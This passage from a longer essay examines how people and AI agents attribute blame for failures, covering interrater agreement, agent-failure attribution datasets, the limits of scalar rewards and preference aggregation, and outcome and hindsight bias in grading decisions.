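Most failures never get a federal investigation, so the people involved have to work out the causes themselves. For *Learning From Software Failures*, researchers interviewed ten engineers at a national space research centre and five at other organisations where failures are costly. None of the ten at the space centre described a formal process for gathering lessons, though the researchers had expected to find careful routines for learning from mistakes. All ten had seen the same kinds of failure recur.

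Half of the ten said nobody wrote lessons down. When a familiar problem came back, they usually asked their most experienced engineer or hoped someone would remember the last time. One engineer said his team studied a problem to fix it, not to learn from it.

The engineers also disagreed about why failures kept recurring. Most blamed the lack of a process for recording and sharing lessons. The most experienced engineer partly blamed the inexperience of young colleagues, and thought the training for new staff left few real gaps. They all worked in the same department and knew the same history, but little of it was written down, so they mostly reasoned from memory. It is therefore impossible to tell how much they would still disagree if they had a shared set of records.

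An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, describes a study of how people use the documents they write after an outage. The researcher followed twelve engineers from three teams at one company for three months. Developers used the documents to look for a "root cause" and to plan new features. Operations engineers used them to follow trends across many incidents, and security engineers used them to decide which threats to work on next. Developers used the phrase "root cause" twice as often as security engineers, who used it twice as often as operations engineers. This difference suggests that even within one company, people want different things from a diagnosis, but it doesn't show that they would explain the same outage differently.

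### Correcting agreement for chance

To measure disagreement, we have to give people the same cases and the same question and count how often their answers match. The raw count can mislead. Suppose two reviewers read the files of 100 failed projects and label the main cause of each as "management" or "technology". Each reviewer chooses "management" 80 times, and they give the same label to 84 projects.

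That sounds like strong agreement. But two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would both choose "management" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the projects, and both choose "technology" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would agree on 68% without reading anything. The usual correction asks how far the reviewers got from there towards perfect agreement:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

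This measure, called Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so these reviewers were halfway between the two. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but works for any number of reviewers, even if some skip some cases. Here it also comes to about 0.5. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

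Studies of why whole software projects fail rarely measure how much informed people disagree, because few people read the full record of the same project. The best measurements come from much smaller failures.

### Agreement about failed AI runs

AI agents are language models that take actions, such as searching the web or running code, and developers often set several of them to work on one task. When the task fails, someone has to read the log to find which agent was responsible. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 such failures from 127 systems. They called the dataset Who&When because three experts had labelled each failure with the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error.

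The definition of a decisive error is close to the but-for test. A step qualifies if correcting it, and then correcting the later steps accordingly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest is the decisive error. The experts applied this definition by reading the logs, which took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes of combined time per failure.

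In the first round the experts divided the logs between them, and each marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain. The three then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed. Afterwards each expert checked another's labels to see whether they had all applied the same standards. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts disagreed when they first voted on each other's uncertain cases, and that the severity of a mistake can be "subtle and even subjective". Since only one expert labelled each log at the start, the study doesn't measure how often two of them would have agreed on the cases they felt sure about.

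Language models often disagreed with the experts' final labels. When GPT-4o read a whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. Guessing would have scored 29% on the automatically assembled systems and 12% on the hand-built one. The best method for finding the decisive step, which showed the model one step at a time, was right only 14.2% of the time. The model's errors partly cancelled out over many cases, and on the hand-built system every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to newer models.

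Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, suspected that missing information was part of the difficulty. The Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not everything it had been shown, and Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the failures, a developer could not reliably assign blame from the log. They built a new set of 220 failed runs with complete records, on which GPT-4o found the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. When it could also rerun the system from a suspect step, it found the right step 33.3% of the time.

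Chen and colleagues also measured agreement between their three annotators before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent, which is within his range for tentative conclusions, and 0.64 for the step, which is just below it. If the labels were spread evenly over 20 steps, two people choosing at random would differ 95% of the time, and an alpha of 0.64 would mean that the annotators differed in about a third of the runs. They do not report how many runs had more than one label in that first round, so the alphas may be based on only part of the set.

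### Two definitions of the decisive step

The annotators in each study followed the same instructions, which removed some disagreements before anyone read a log. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. The run could still have succeeded until the checker missed the error, so the checker is to blame under this definition. Under the definition in Who&When, the agent that invented the fact is to blame, because its step was the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run.

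The same thing happens with the billing project. Suppose the law fixed the date first, the city changed its requirements next, and the team cut the testing last. If we treat the date as a correctable mistake, it is the decisive error under the first study's definition, because it is the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the collapse. Under the second study's definition, the decisive step is the city's late change to its requirements, because the launch could still have worked until then but was bound to fail afterwards if nobody could move the date.

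Two groups of annotators could therefore each reach an alpha of 1 and still disagree with each other about every case of this kind. Alpha measures how consistently people apply one definition and doesn't capture disagreement about which definition to use. The choice of definition determines whether the city should look at how the law sets dates or at its own change requests.

### What discussion removes

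In both studies the annotators discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels. The natural interpretation is that most of the original disagreement came from mistakes. An annotator might have missed a line in a long log, or not opened a web page that an agent had visited, and changed their mind when a colleague pointed it out. If informed people usually agree after looking at the evidence together, premise 3 is doubtful.

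But the annotators had instructions to reach agreement, so we can infer little from the fact that they did. Under the Who&When guidelines, they were to "allow for some subjectivity" and to name one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. In such cases there may be no right answer to find, and the group can only settle on a convention. People may also defer to whoever is most senior or confident. Zhang and colleagues tried to guard against simple outvoting by asking that everyone be persuaded, but a group can be persuaded of something false.

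A second panel would help to tell these readings apart. If two groups discussed the same failures separately and arrived at the same labels, their first disagreements were probably slips. If each group became unanimous about a different answer, discussion was producing agreement without finding the cause. Neither study reports such a test. Where a system can be run again, researchers can also check more directly by correcting the suspect step and seeing what happens. Chen and colleagues did this with the models' suggestions, but followed each rerun for only three steps. They had found that many failures came from the design of the whole system, so correcting one step might not rescue the task.

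The failures in Who&When are unusually easy to study. The logs run from 5 to 130 steps and list every agent's output in order, and the annotators had no stake in who got the blame. The record of HealthCare.gov included several thousand poorly organised documents in one repository alone, and much of the rest came from interviews with people whose reputations depended on the findings. Knowing how a project ended can also distort what people remember of it, although HHS OIG could point to 18 written warnings from before the launch. Independent reviewers of a whole project would probably agree less often than the Who&When annotators did, at least if they had to be as precise. They might agree more often on a broad question, such as whether weak leadership was one of the causes.

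A developer could remove much of this disagreement by giving everyone the same records, the same question and the same definition of a cause. Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it is about people who share all three, since the best evidence shows that they agree well beyond chance even before they speak to each other. It is more plausible for the people who actually argue about failed projects. CGI Federal and CMS, for example, could read the same files and still have different reasons for asking what went wrong.

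## Whether a single score can express a good diagnosis

Premise 4 is that no single score adequately represents the disagreement between informed people. This conflates two claims. The stronger one is that no suitable reward function exists, so any set of numbers would misrepresent what people want from a diagnosis. The weaker one is that a suitable function exists but nobody can write it down.

If a reviewer can rank any set of diagnoses from worst to best, we can number them in that order, and the numbers will match her ranking. A suitable reward function therefore exists for her, even if she can't explain how she ranks. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) suggest using human feedback for such goals, which they describe as "I'll know it when I see it".

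### What one number can hold

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it expresses, and that many different sets of numbers can express the same preferences. Similarly, in training, four attempts that score 70, 20, 20 and 70 get the same advantages as four that score 1, 0, 0 and 1.

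Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, made the different claim that the abilities we call intelligence can arise from maximising reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that only minimises hunger still needs perception to identify good nuts and memory to find them again. By the same reasoning, a system rewarded for running successful software projects might also learn to diagnose failures. Developers could then train it without scoring its diagnoses, though this would take a great many projects.

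*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replied that most real decisions involve several conflicting aims, and that a weighted sum of those aims can't reach every sensible compromise. Suppose readers mark three diagnoses out of 10, first for accuracy and then for how easy they are to act on. One gets 10 and 0, another 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. The third may be the only useful one, but no choice of weights gives it the highest score. If the weights add up to 1, its weighted sum is always 4, and one of the other two always gets at least 5.

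A single score doesn't have to be a weighted sum, though. Taking the lower of the two marks gives 0, 0 and 4, so the balanced diagnosis scores highest. Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, like putting accuracy first and using ease of action only to break ties. No single number can represent such a priority if both qualities vary continuously, but with whole marks from 0 to 10, 11 × accuracy + ease represents it exactly. These objections show that developers can easily combine marks badly, but not that a single score is inadequate.

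The reply's more practical objection is that aims change. A system that receives a separate reward for each aim can keep learning about all of them and adapt quickly when their importance changes, while one that has only ever received the total has no basis for adapting. A city might want a diagnosis this year to settle a claim for damages and next year to plan a new project, and a total computed for the first purpose would be a poor guide to the second.

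### Scoring the parts or the whole

Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action and not on what happened earlier, can't express every goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "always move in the same direction" on a grid. There are four ways to obey, and no Markov reward makes those four behaviours better than all the others.

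The same difficulty can arise with a report on the billing project. Suppose the report has a findings section and a recommendations section, and each can focus on either the date or the testing. The city doesn't mind which, as long as the two sections match. A reward function that scores each section separately and adds the scores can't express this preference. The two consistent reports contain the same four sections between them as the two inconsistent ones, so both pairs have the same total score, and the consistent reports can't both score higher than the inconsistent ones.

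The remedy is to score the whole report at once, as the training scheme described earlier does with each attempt. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that takes a fully described task in a finite environment and either constructs a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. The procedure translates a goal into rewards, so somebody has to know the goal first.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that, under their reading of the hypothesis, a Markov reward can express a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

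1. Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
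5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history, as it can when a developer scores complete reports. But they exclude some reasonable goals. A city might want the most useful reports possible while keeping their average risk of libelling a contractor below some limit. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit on an average can violate both independence and continuity. A developer can penalise each libel, but a penalty does not by itself guarantee that the average risk stays below the limit.

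### Diagnoses that one judge cannot compare

A judge who finds two diagnoses incomparable, rather than equally good, violates completeness. To illustrate the difference, Bowling and colleagues contrast someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana and someone who has no preference at all between justice and mercy.

A small improvement can show whether two diagnoses are equally good. Suppose a reviewer prefers neither the lawyer's diagnosis of the billing project nor the engineer's. The lawyer then corrects a wrong date in hers, which makes it slightly better. If the two diagnoses had been equally good, the corrected one would now be better than the engineer's. But the reviewer may still have no preference, because the corrected date doesn't help her decide whether the city should give up late changes or fixed deadlines.

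No scores can represent the reviewer's position. If she has to give the two original diagnoses the same score, say 1, and the corrected one a higher score, say 2, the corrected diagnosis also outscores the engineer's. When all three form a group, the advantage formula gives the corrected diagnosis +1.41 and the other two −0.71. Training would make the engineer's diagnosis less likely because of a preference the reviewer doesn't have.

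*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) concludes that writing down a reward function rules out incomparable values. It also quotes the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observed that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. If diagnoses are like this, the reviewer may be able to compare them once she knows what they are for.

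### Three reviewers and a cycle

The discussion so far has assumed a single judge. With several judges, the scores can fail even if each judge's preferences are complete and consistent. Suppose three reviewers rank three diagnoses. Diagnosis A puts most of the blame on the fixed date, B on the late changes and C on the thin testing.

| Reviewer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
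| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three reviewers compare diagnoses A, B and C. Reviewers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, reviewers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and reviewers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but no score can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no vote is tied, some score matches all the majorities exactly when they contain no such cycle.

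A reward model trained on these votes must still give each diagnosis a single score. Each diagnosis wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, which averages to a half, so the best fit to the votes gives all three the same score. If a training group contains only these diagnoses, their advantages are all zero, and the model being trained learns nothing about which is better.

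Although the votes favour none of the three diagnoses, random variation in training would probably leave one with a slightly higher score and bias the system towards it, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. The advantage formula makes this worse because it divides by the spread of the scores. Scores of 0.01, 0 and 0 give the first diagnosis an advantage of +1.41, the same as scores of 100, 0 and 0 would.

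How often cycles occur depends on how people disagree. Liu, Long and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three answers produce a cycle. They also proved that if rankings are assigned at random in a certain way, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Disagreements about projects are probably less random. If reviewers' opinions lie along one line, say from blaming management to blaming technology, and each reviewer prefers diagnoses closer to their own position, majorities can't form a cycle. The lawyer and the engineer may disagree in this way.

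### Sixty against forty

Even without a cycle, a score can lose most of what reviewers said. Suppose 60 of 100 reviewers prefer diagnosis A and 40 prefer diagnosis C. The usual statistical model turns this split into a gap between two scores:

score of A − score of C = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The gap of 0.41 accurately reflects the split, because putting it back into the model's formula gives a 60% chance of preferring A. But a system trained to maximise the score will give A, the majority's diagnosis, every time rather than 60% of the time. If we set C's score to 0, a system that gives A with probability *p* has an expected score of 0.41*p*, which is highest when *p* is 1. The system would do the same if the reviewers had split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

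Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour, which softens this result. If the model starts by giving each diagnosis half the time and the penalty has a weight of 1, the best strategy is to give A exactly 60% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the figure is about 98%. Liu, Long and colleagues note that the weight is typically small in practice. A different starting point would change these percentages, so even a large penalty preserves the reviewers' split only by luck.

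If the 40 reviewers misread the schedule, giving A every time is the right policy. That policy is worse if they wanted the diagnosis for a different purpose, because the system will never serve that purpose. A developer can't tell from the votes alone which of these is true.

### What the votes leave out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model never sees, such as who the reviewer is, what they want or which instructions they received. The paper proves that the usual fitting method then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average chance that an answer beats another one. The name comes from a voting rule that, with three options, gives 0 points to a voter's last choice, 1 to the second and 2 to the first.

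Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example about colours that applies equally well to diagnoses. Two reviewers rank the diagnoses A, C, B, and three rank them B, A, C. A majority ranks B first, but A gets 7 points, B gets 6 and C gets 2, so the reward model gives A the highest score. If nobody had written diagnosis C, B would have won by three votes to two. A developer could therefore change which diagnosis training favours by adding one that nobody ranks first.

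Reviewers could also exploit the rule. If the three supporters of B pretend to rank A last, A falls to 4 points and C rises to 5, so B wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences. This weakness would be serious in a dispute like the one over HealthCare.gov, where the people who knew most about the work also had reputations to protect.

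The scores do not have to follow a Borda count. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites later results showing that suitable weights in the fitting process can make the scores respect majorities. But these weights cannot recover how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose eight users in ten lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and two gain 20. Showing it brings an average gain of 3.2 points, but users would vote against it eight to two. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

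One proposal is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, with a probability for each score. A test of this method used comparisons in which some raters had judged chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. In one version of the method, the content of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness, and 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness. On the mixed data this fell to 53%, which was a correct indication that the model lacked information that affected the ratings.

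The predicted range also helped in choosing between answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Another version of the new method, which ranked answers by the low end of their range, did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers was slightly lower, at 66% compared with 68%.

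A developer still has to choose how to turn the range of scores into one number for training, and that choice can change which diagnosis ranks higher. Suppose half the reviewers give one diagnosis 10 and the other half give it 0, while everyone gives a second diagnosis 4. The first has the higher average, 5 against 4, but the second has the higher minimum, 4 against 0.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores by having two models compete to produce the answer that people are more likely to prefer. With the three-way cycle, the best strategy is to give each diagnosis a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. But Liu, Long and colleagues proved that if one answer beats every other by a majority, the only stable strategy is to give that answer every time. In the two-way split, Nash learning would therefore never give the diagnosis that the 40 reviewers prefer. *Beyond RLHF and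 NLHF* (2025) aims instead for answers in proportion to the population's preferences, which would mean giving A 60% of the time. This is fairer across many cities, but each city would still read only one side's diagnosis.

### Putting the dispute into the report

A single report can contain more than one diagnosis. Let D be a report explaining that the collapse needed the fixed date together with either late changes or thin testing, and setting out the grounds for concentrating on each. Suppose each of the three reviewers in the cycle still likes their own favourite best but puts D second. D then beats each of A, B and C by two votes to one, and its fitted score is ln 2, or about 0.69, above each of theirs. The cycle among A, B and C remains, but training now clearly favours D, the report that gives the city the most information.

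This addresses the problem, because a single number is rewarding a fair account of a disagreement. But a smaller version of the problem remains. Somebody must decide which rival diagnoses deserve space and which one comes first, and reviewers' preferences could form a new cycle over three versions of D with different openings. That would matter less, since every version would still contain all the arguments. A greater danger is that the model learns to present every question as a dispute. A report that gives equal space to a strike that never happened is worse than one that leaves it out, so the score also has to penalise false balance.

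Stating the purpose of a diagnosis helps with votes too, as it did with deciding which causes mattered most. If the reviewers are told the purpose and the model is given it as input, it is no longer hidden context. Perhaps the 60 reviewers wanted the one change that would have saved the launch, while the 40 wanted to know which planned work the team had skipped. If reviewers were asked these questions separately, they might agree almost unanimously on A for the first and C for the second. A model trained on both questions could give each reader the right answer. The stated purpose also gives the reviewer who found two diagnoses incomparable a basis for comparing them.

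But the disagreement returns when somebody asks why the project failed without saying what the answer is for. The developer then has to choose a default purpose, train the model to ask for one, or train it to answer for several. Still, people face the same choice when they commission a human investigator, as members of Congress did with GAO.

Premise 4 is therefore true of a reward that puts rival one-cause diagnoses to a vote, since majority preferences can be circular or the result can ignore a large minority. It is not true of all rewards that use a single score, because a score can also measure how fairly a report represents the disagreement or how well it answers a stated question.

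### When the score exists but the formula misses

The weaker claim, that nobody can write down the suitable function, has some support even for failures with a known cause. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that diagnoses software faults in driverless mining trucks. Several AI analysts examine the same recording of an incident with different methods. A separate model rates each hypothesis on five criteria, and a fixed formula combines the ratings with the number of analysts that proposed the hypothesis.

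One of the system's top three hypotheses pointed to a faulty file in 10 of 12 past incidents that engineers had already fixed, compared with 8 for a single AI agent using the same model and tools. In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. It had briefly exceeded a speed threshold, which switched off its search for ground it couldn't drive on. Only one analyst worked this out. Two human experts and two AI judges all rated that hypothesis 4 or 5 out of 5, but the system ranked it third, partly because the formula favours hypotheses that several analysts share.

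Seegers and colleagues used the formula only to rank hypotheses. If a developer used it as a reward to train a model and put those three hypotheses in the same group, the one that matched the engineers' repair would get a negative advantage. Agreement was of some use, since eight of the nine top accepted hypotheses had come from more than one analyst. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of rejected hypotheses that had also come from more than one analyst.

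Across all 36 hypotheses, the correlation between the formula's scores and the experts' average ratings was only 0.02. The scores were not meant to be comparable between incidents, and training only compares attempts at the same question, so this low correlation matters less than it seems to. In 7 of 9 incidents, the formula's top-ranked hypothesis was one that one expert accepted, compared with about 4.7 expected from a random order. For the other expert, the formula did no better than chance.

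One expert accepted a hypothesis in 9 incidents and the other in only 4, but the stricter expert accepted nothing that the other had rejected. Training would remove some of this disagreement, because the formula subtracts the group's average. An expert who marks every hypothesis half a point lower than a colleague therefore produces the same advantages. Shared mistakes would be harder to remove, because all the AI analysts ran on the same underlying model and several of them could agree on a wrong hypothesis for the same bad reason.

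## Grading a diagnosis by what happens afterwards

A developer could grade the results of following a diagnosis instead of the diagnosis itself. The model in training would diagnose the billing project's failure and recommend lessons. Later projects would follow those lessons, and the developer would reward the model only if those projects succeeded. The developer wouldn't need a panel of reviewers or agreement about which cause mattered most, and a persuasive report would earn no reward if its lessons didn't work.

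Premise 5 is that this plan fails because later outcomes are too few, too slow and too dependent on luck. The plan also requires people to agree on what counts as success, which can be hard, as Linberg's case study showed. But the problems in premise 5 would remain even if they agreed.

### Eighteen months of other people's decisions

Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions deserve credit or blame for a later result. It is hard here because the adviser makes one decision and other people make nearly all the rest. Suppose the adviser recommends full testing and the city launches its next system eighteen months later. By then, officials have chosen which recommendations to adopt and a contractor has interpreted them. The finance office may have asked for changes, and good engineers may have joined or left. If the launch succeeds, training reinforces the whole report, including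 any bad advice that the officials ignored.

A project's result may depend little on the advice the team received. Suppose the billing project's rule also applies to the city's later projects, half of which have fixed dates and, independently, half have late changes. Projects without a fixed date will succeed whether or not the team tests fully, so the adviser gets undeserved credit in half of all cases. Projects with both a fixed date and late changes will fail either way, so it gets undeserved blame in a quarter of cases. Full testing makes a difference only in the remaining quarter, where the date is fixed and there are no late changes.

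When training a model on mathematics, a developer deals with luck by comparing many attempts at the same question. Comparing 16 diagnoses would require at least 16 later projects, which would differ in much more than the advice they followed. The developer could assign the advice at random, so that the best-run projects did not all pick the best advice, but chance differences would remain, and only a large number of projects could average them out.

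### How many projects it would take

Suppose half of all projects succeed without a certain lesson and 55% succeed with it. The lesson is well worth having, because it would rescue 50 projects in every 1,000. To detect the improvement, the developer compares a group of projects that follow the lesson with an equally large group that don't. The usual formula for the number of projects in each group is:

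*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the lesson has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The calculation is 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 projects in each group. A developer who could enrol 100 projects a year would need about 31 years to fill both groups.

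The number falls quickly for larger effects, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Success rate without the lesson | Success rate with it | Projects needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% | 60% | about 385 |
| 50% | 70% | about 90 |
| 50% | 80% | about 36 |

In the invented city, if half the teams would otherwise cut their testing, a lesson that made every team test fully would raise the success rate from 62.5% to 75%. Detecting that increase would take about 210 projects in each group.

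The developer can also reduce the number of projects needed by recording how far each one overran its budget, instead of only whether it succeeded. Suppose the overruns follow a bell curve and "success" means an overrun below the usual midpoint. A rise in the success rate from 50% to 55% then corresponds to a shift in the average overrun of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Detecting that shift from the overruns takes about 990 projects in each group, compared with 1,560 using only success or failure. If facts known at the start, such as the project's size, predict half of the variation in overruns, subtracting their effect reduces the number to about 500. But padded estimates would make the overruns look smaller, just as they made the success rates in the CHAOS reports look better.

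Training doesn't require this much certainty about each lesson. Suppose the developer compares pairs of projects, where one project follows the better lesson and the other doesn't. In half of the pairs, both projects succeed or both fail, and the model learns nothing. In the other half, the project with the better lesson is the one that succeeds 55% of the time. A single pair therefore pushes the model in the wrong direction almost as often as in the right one, but over many pairs the errors tend to cancel. The pairs don't all have to test the same lesson, since a model might learn from a thousand different failures that specific lessons work better than vague ones. So 1,560 gives an idea of the scale, but it isn't a minimum for training. The mathematics model that Guo and colleagues trained made more than five million attempts, and its scores depended far less on luck.

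### Judging a bet by its result

A developer who is short of projects might ask reviewers to judge, for each one, whether the adviser's lessons were good. Reviewers could allow for circumstances that a success rate doesn't reflect, such as a contractor's bankruptcy. But they would know how each project ended, and this would probably affect the grades they gave.

A decision can be sound given what the decision-maker knew at the time and still turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people judge decisions separately from their outcomes. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated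 the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but the outcome influenced their ratings too.

Medical cases leave room for doubt about what the physician knew, so Baron and Hershey also tried gambles with stated odds. In one case, a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the certain $200 instead, the outcome of the gamble he had declined still affected the ratings. Students rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

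The last experiment is closest to rewarding an adviser. In it, 111 students each imagined that another student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning them $20 each. One deck was half red and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown mix. In one version, the other student drew from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. Yet the students rewarded the worse decision-maker for being lucky. When both draws won, 13 of 29 became more willing to let the other student decide for them, and only one became less willing. When both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

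In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. They generally thought the outcome should count. But even the 44 who thought it shouldn't gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, so asking graders to ignore the result is unlikely to be enough.

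In training, even a slight bias of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose a grader reads two equally good sets of lessons, one followed by a success and the other by an unlucky failure, and scores the first set slightly higher. If the group contains only these two sets, the advantage formula gives them +1 and −1, however small the difference in scores.

Results are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result may reveal something about what the decision-maker knew, if the judge has no better information. People can also learn the odds from a series of results, just as they can learn the mix of cards in the mystery deck from repeated draws. An automatic reward for success relies on results being evidence in this way. It involves no human judge who could be biased, but it fully rewards every decision that succeeds by luck, so it is fair only on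 average over many projects.

### Thinking the signs were obvious

Knowing the result also changes what people think they could have predicted. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the description and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups also read a final sentence presenting one of the outcomes as true, so most of them had false information.

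Students who read no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that result 38.4%, compared with 21.3% from students who read no outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all versions of the experiment. In every one, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When he asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the effect was still 9.2 points.

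The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers became cautious only after heavy setbacks. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a success with 890 participants in 2021 and failures in 2024 and 2025. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than Fischhoff's figures suggest.

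Hindsight bias could distort a reward in two ways. Suppose the adviser gave a later project a 30% chance of collapsing, which was reasonable at the time, and the project collapsed. A grader who now thinks the signs were obvious would mark the adviser down for complacency. The grader might also give more weight to facts that fit the outcome. For example, they might reward a diagnosis for emphasising thin testing, even though equally thin testing would have seemed unimportant if the project had launched successfully.

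The developer could hide the results from the graders, which would prevent both outcome bias and hindsight bias. But then the marks would contain no information from the later projects, so there would be no reason to wait for their results.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments kind if people learn the right lessons from experience in them, and wicked if they don't. Feedback in a kind environment is plentiful and accurate, and it links each result to the action that produced it, while feedback in a wicked environment is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth (2002) warns in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* that people in wicked environments can become confident in responses that are quite inaccurate.

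His best-known example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who had a reputation for spotting typhoid early. The physician felt patients' tongues and predicted that they would develop the disease. He was always right because he was carrying typhoid from one patient to the next on his hands, so seeing more patients would only have made him more confident.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) explains such errors as a mismatch between the setting in which people learn something and the setting in which they apply it. An employer who assigns the best mentors to the candidates with the best test scores will overestimate how well the test predicts performance. Similarly, if the city assigns its best staff to projects that adopt the adviser's lessons, those projects may succeed because of the staff. Enrolling 1,560 projects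 in each group wouldn't correct this mistake, because a larger sample reduces random error but not systematic error.

Hogarth and colleagues also describe the "hot stove" effect, in which managers abandon a new process after one bad experience and never find out whether it usually works. Similarly, if the first few projects that follow a good lesson fail through bad luck, training by reward can make the adviser less likely to recommend it. Fewer later projects then apply the lesson, so the mistake takes longer to correct.

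A software project contains both kind and wicked environments. *Kind and Wicked* (2024), a blog post about Hogarth's idea, puts computer science in the kind category because compilers point out errors immediately. It describes wicked environments as common in complex systems involving people, which would include the meetings where the city changed its requirements.

### Whether software managers can trust their experience

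Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuition. They wrote a paper together expecting to disagree, but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that intuition is trustworthy only under two conditions.

- The environment must contain **valid cues**, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next.
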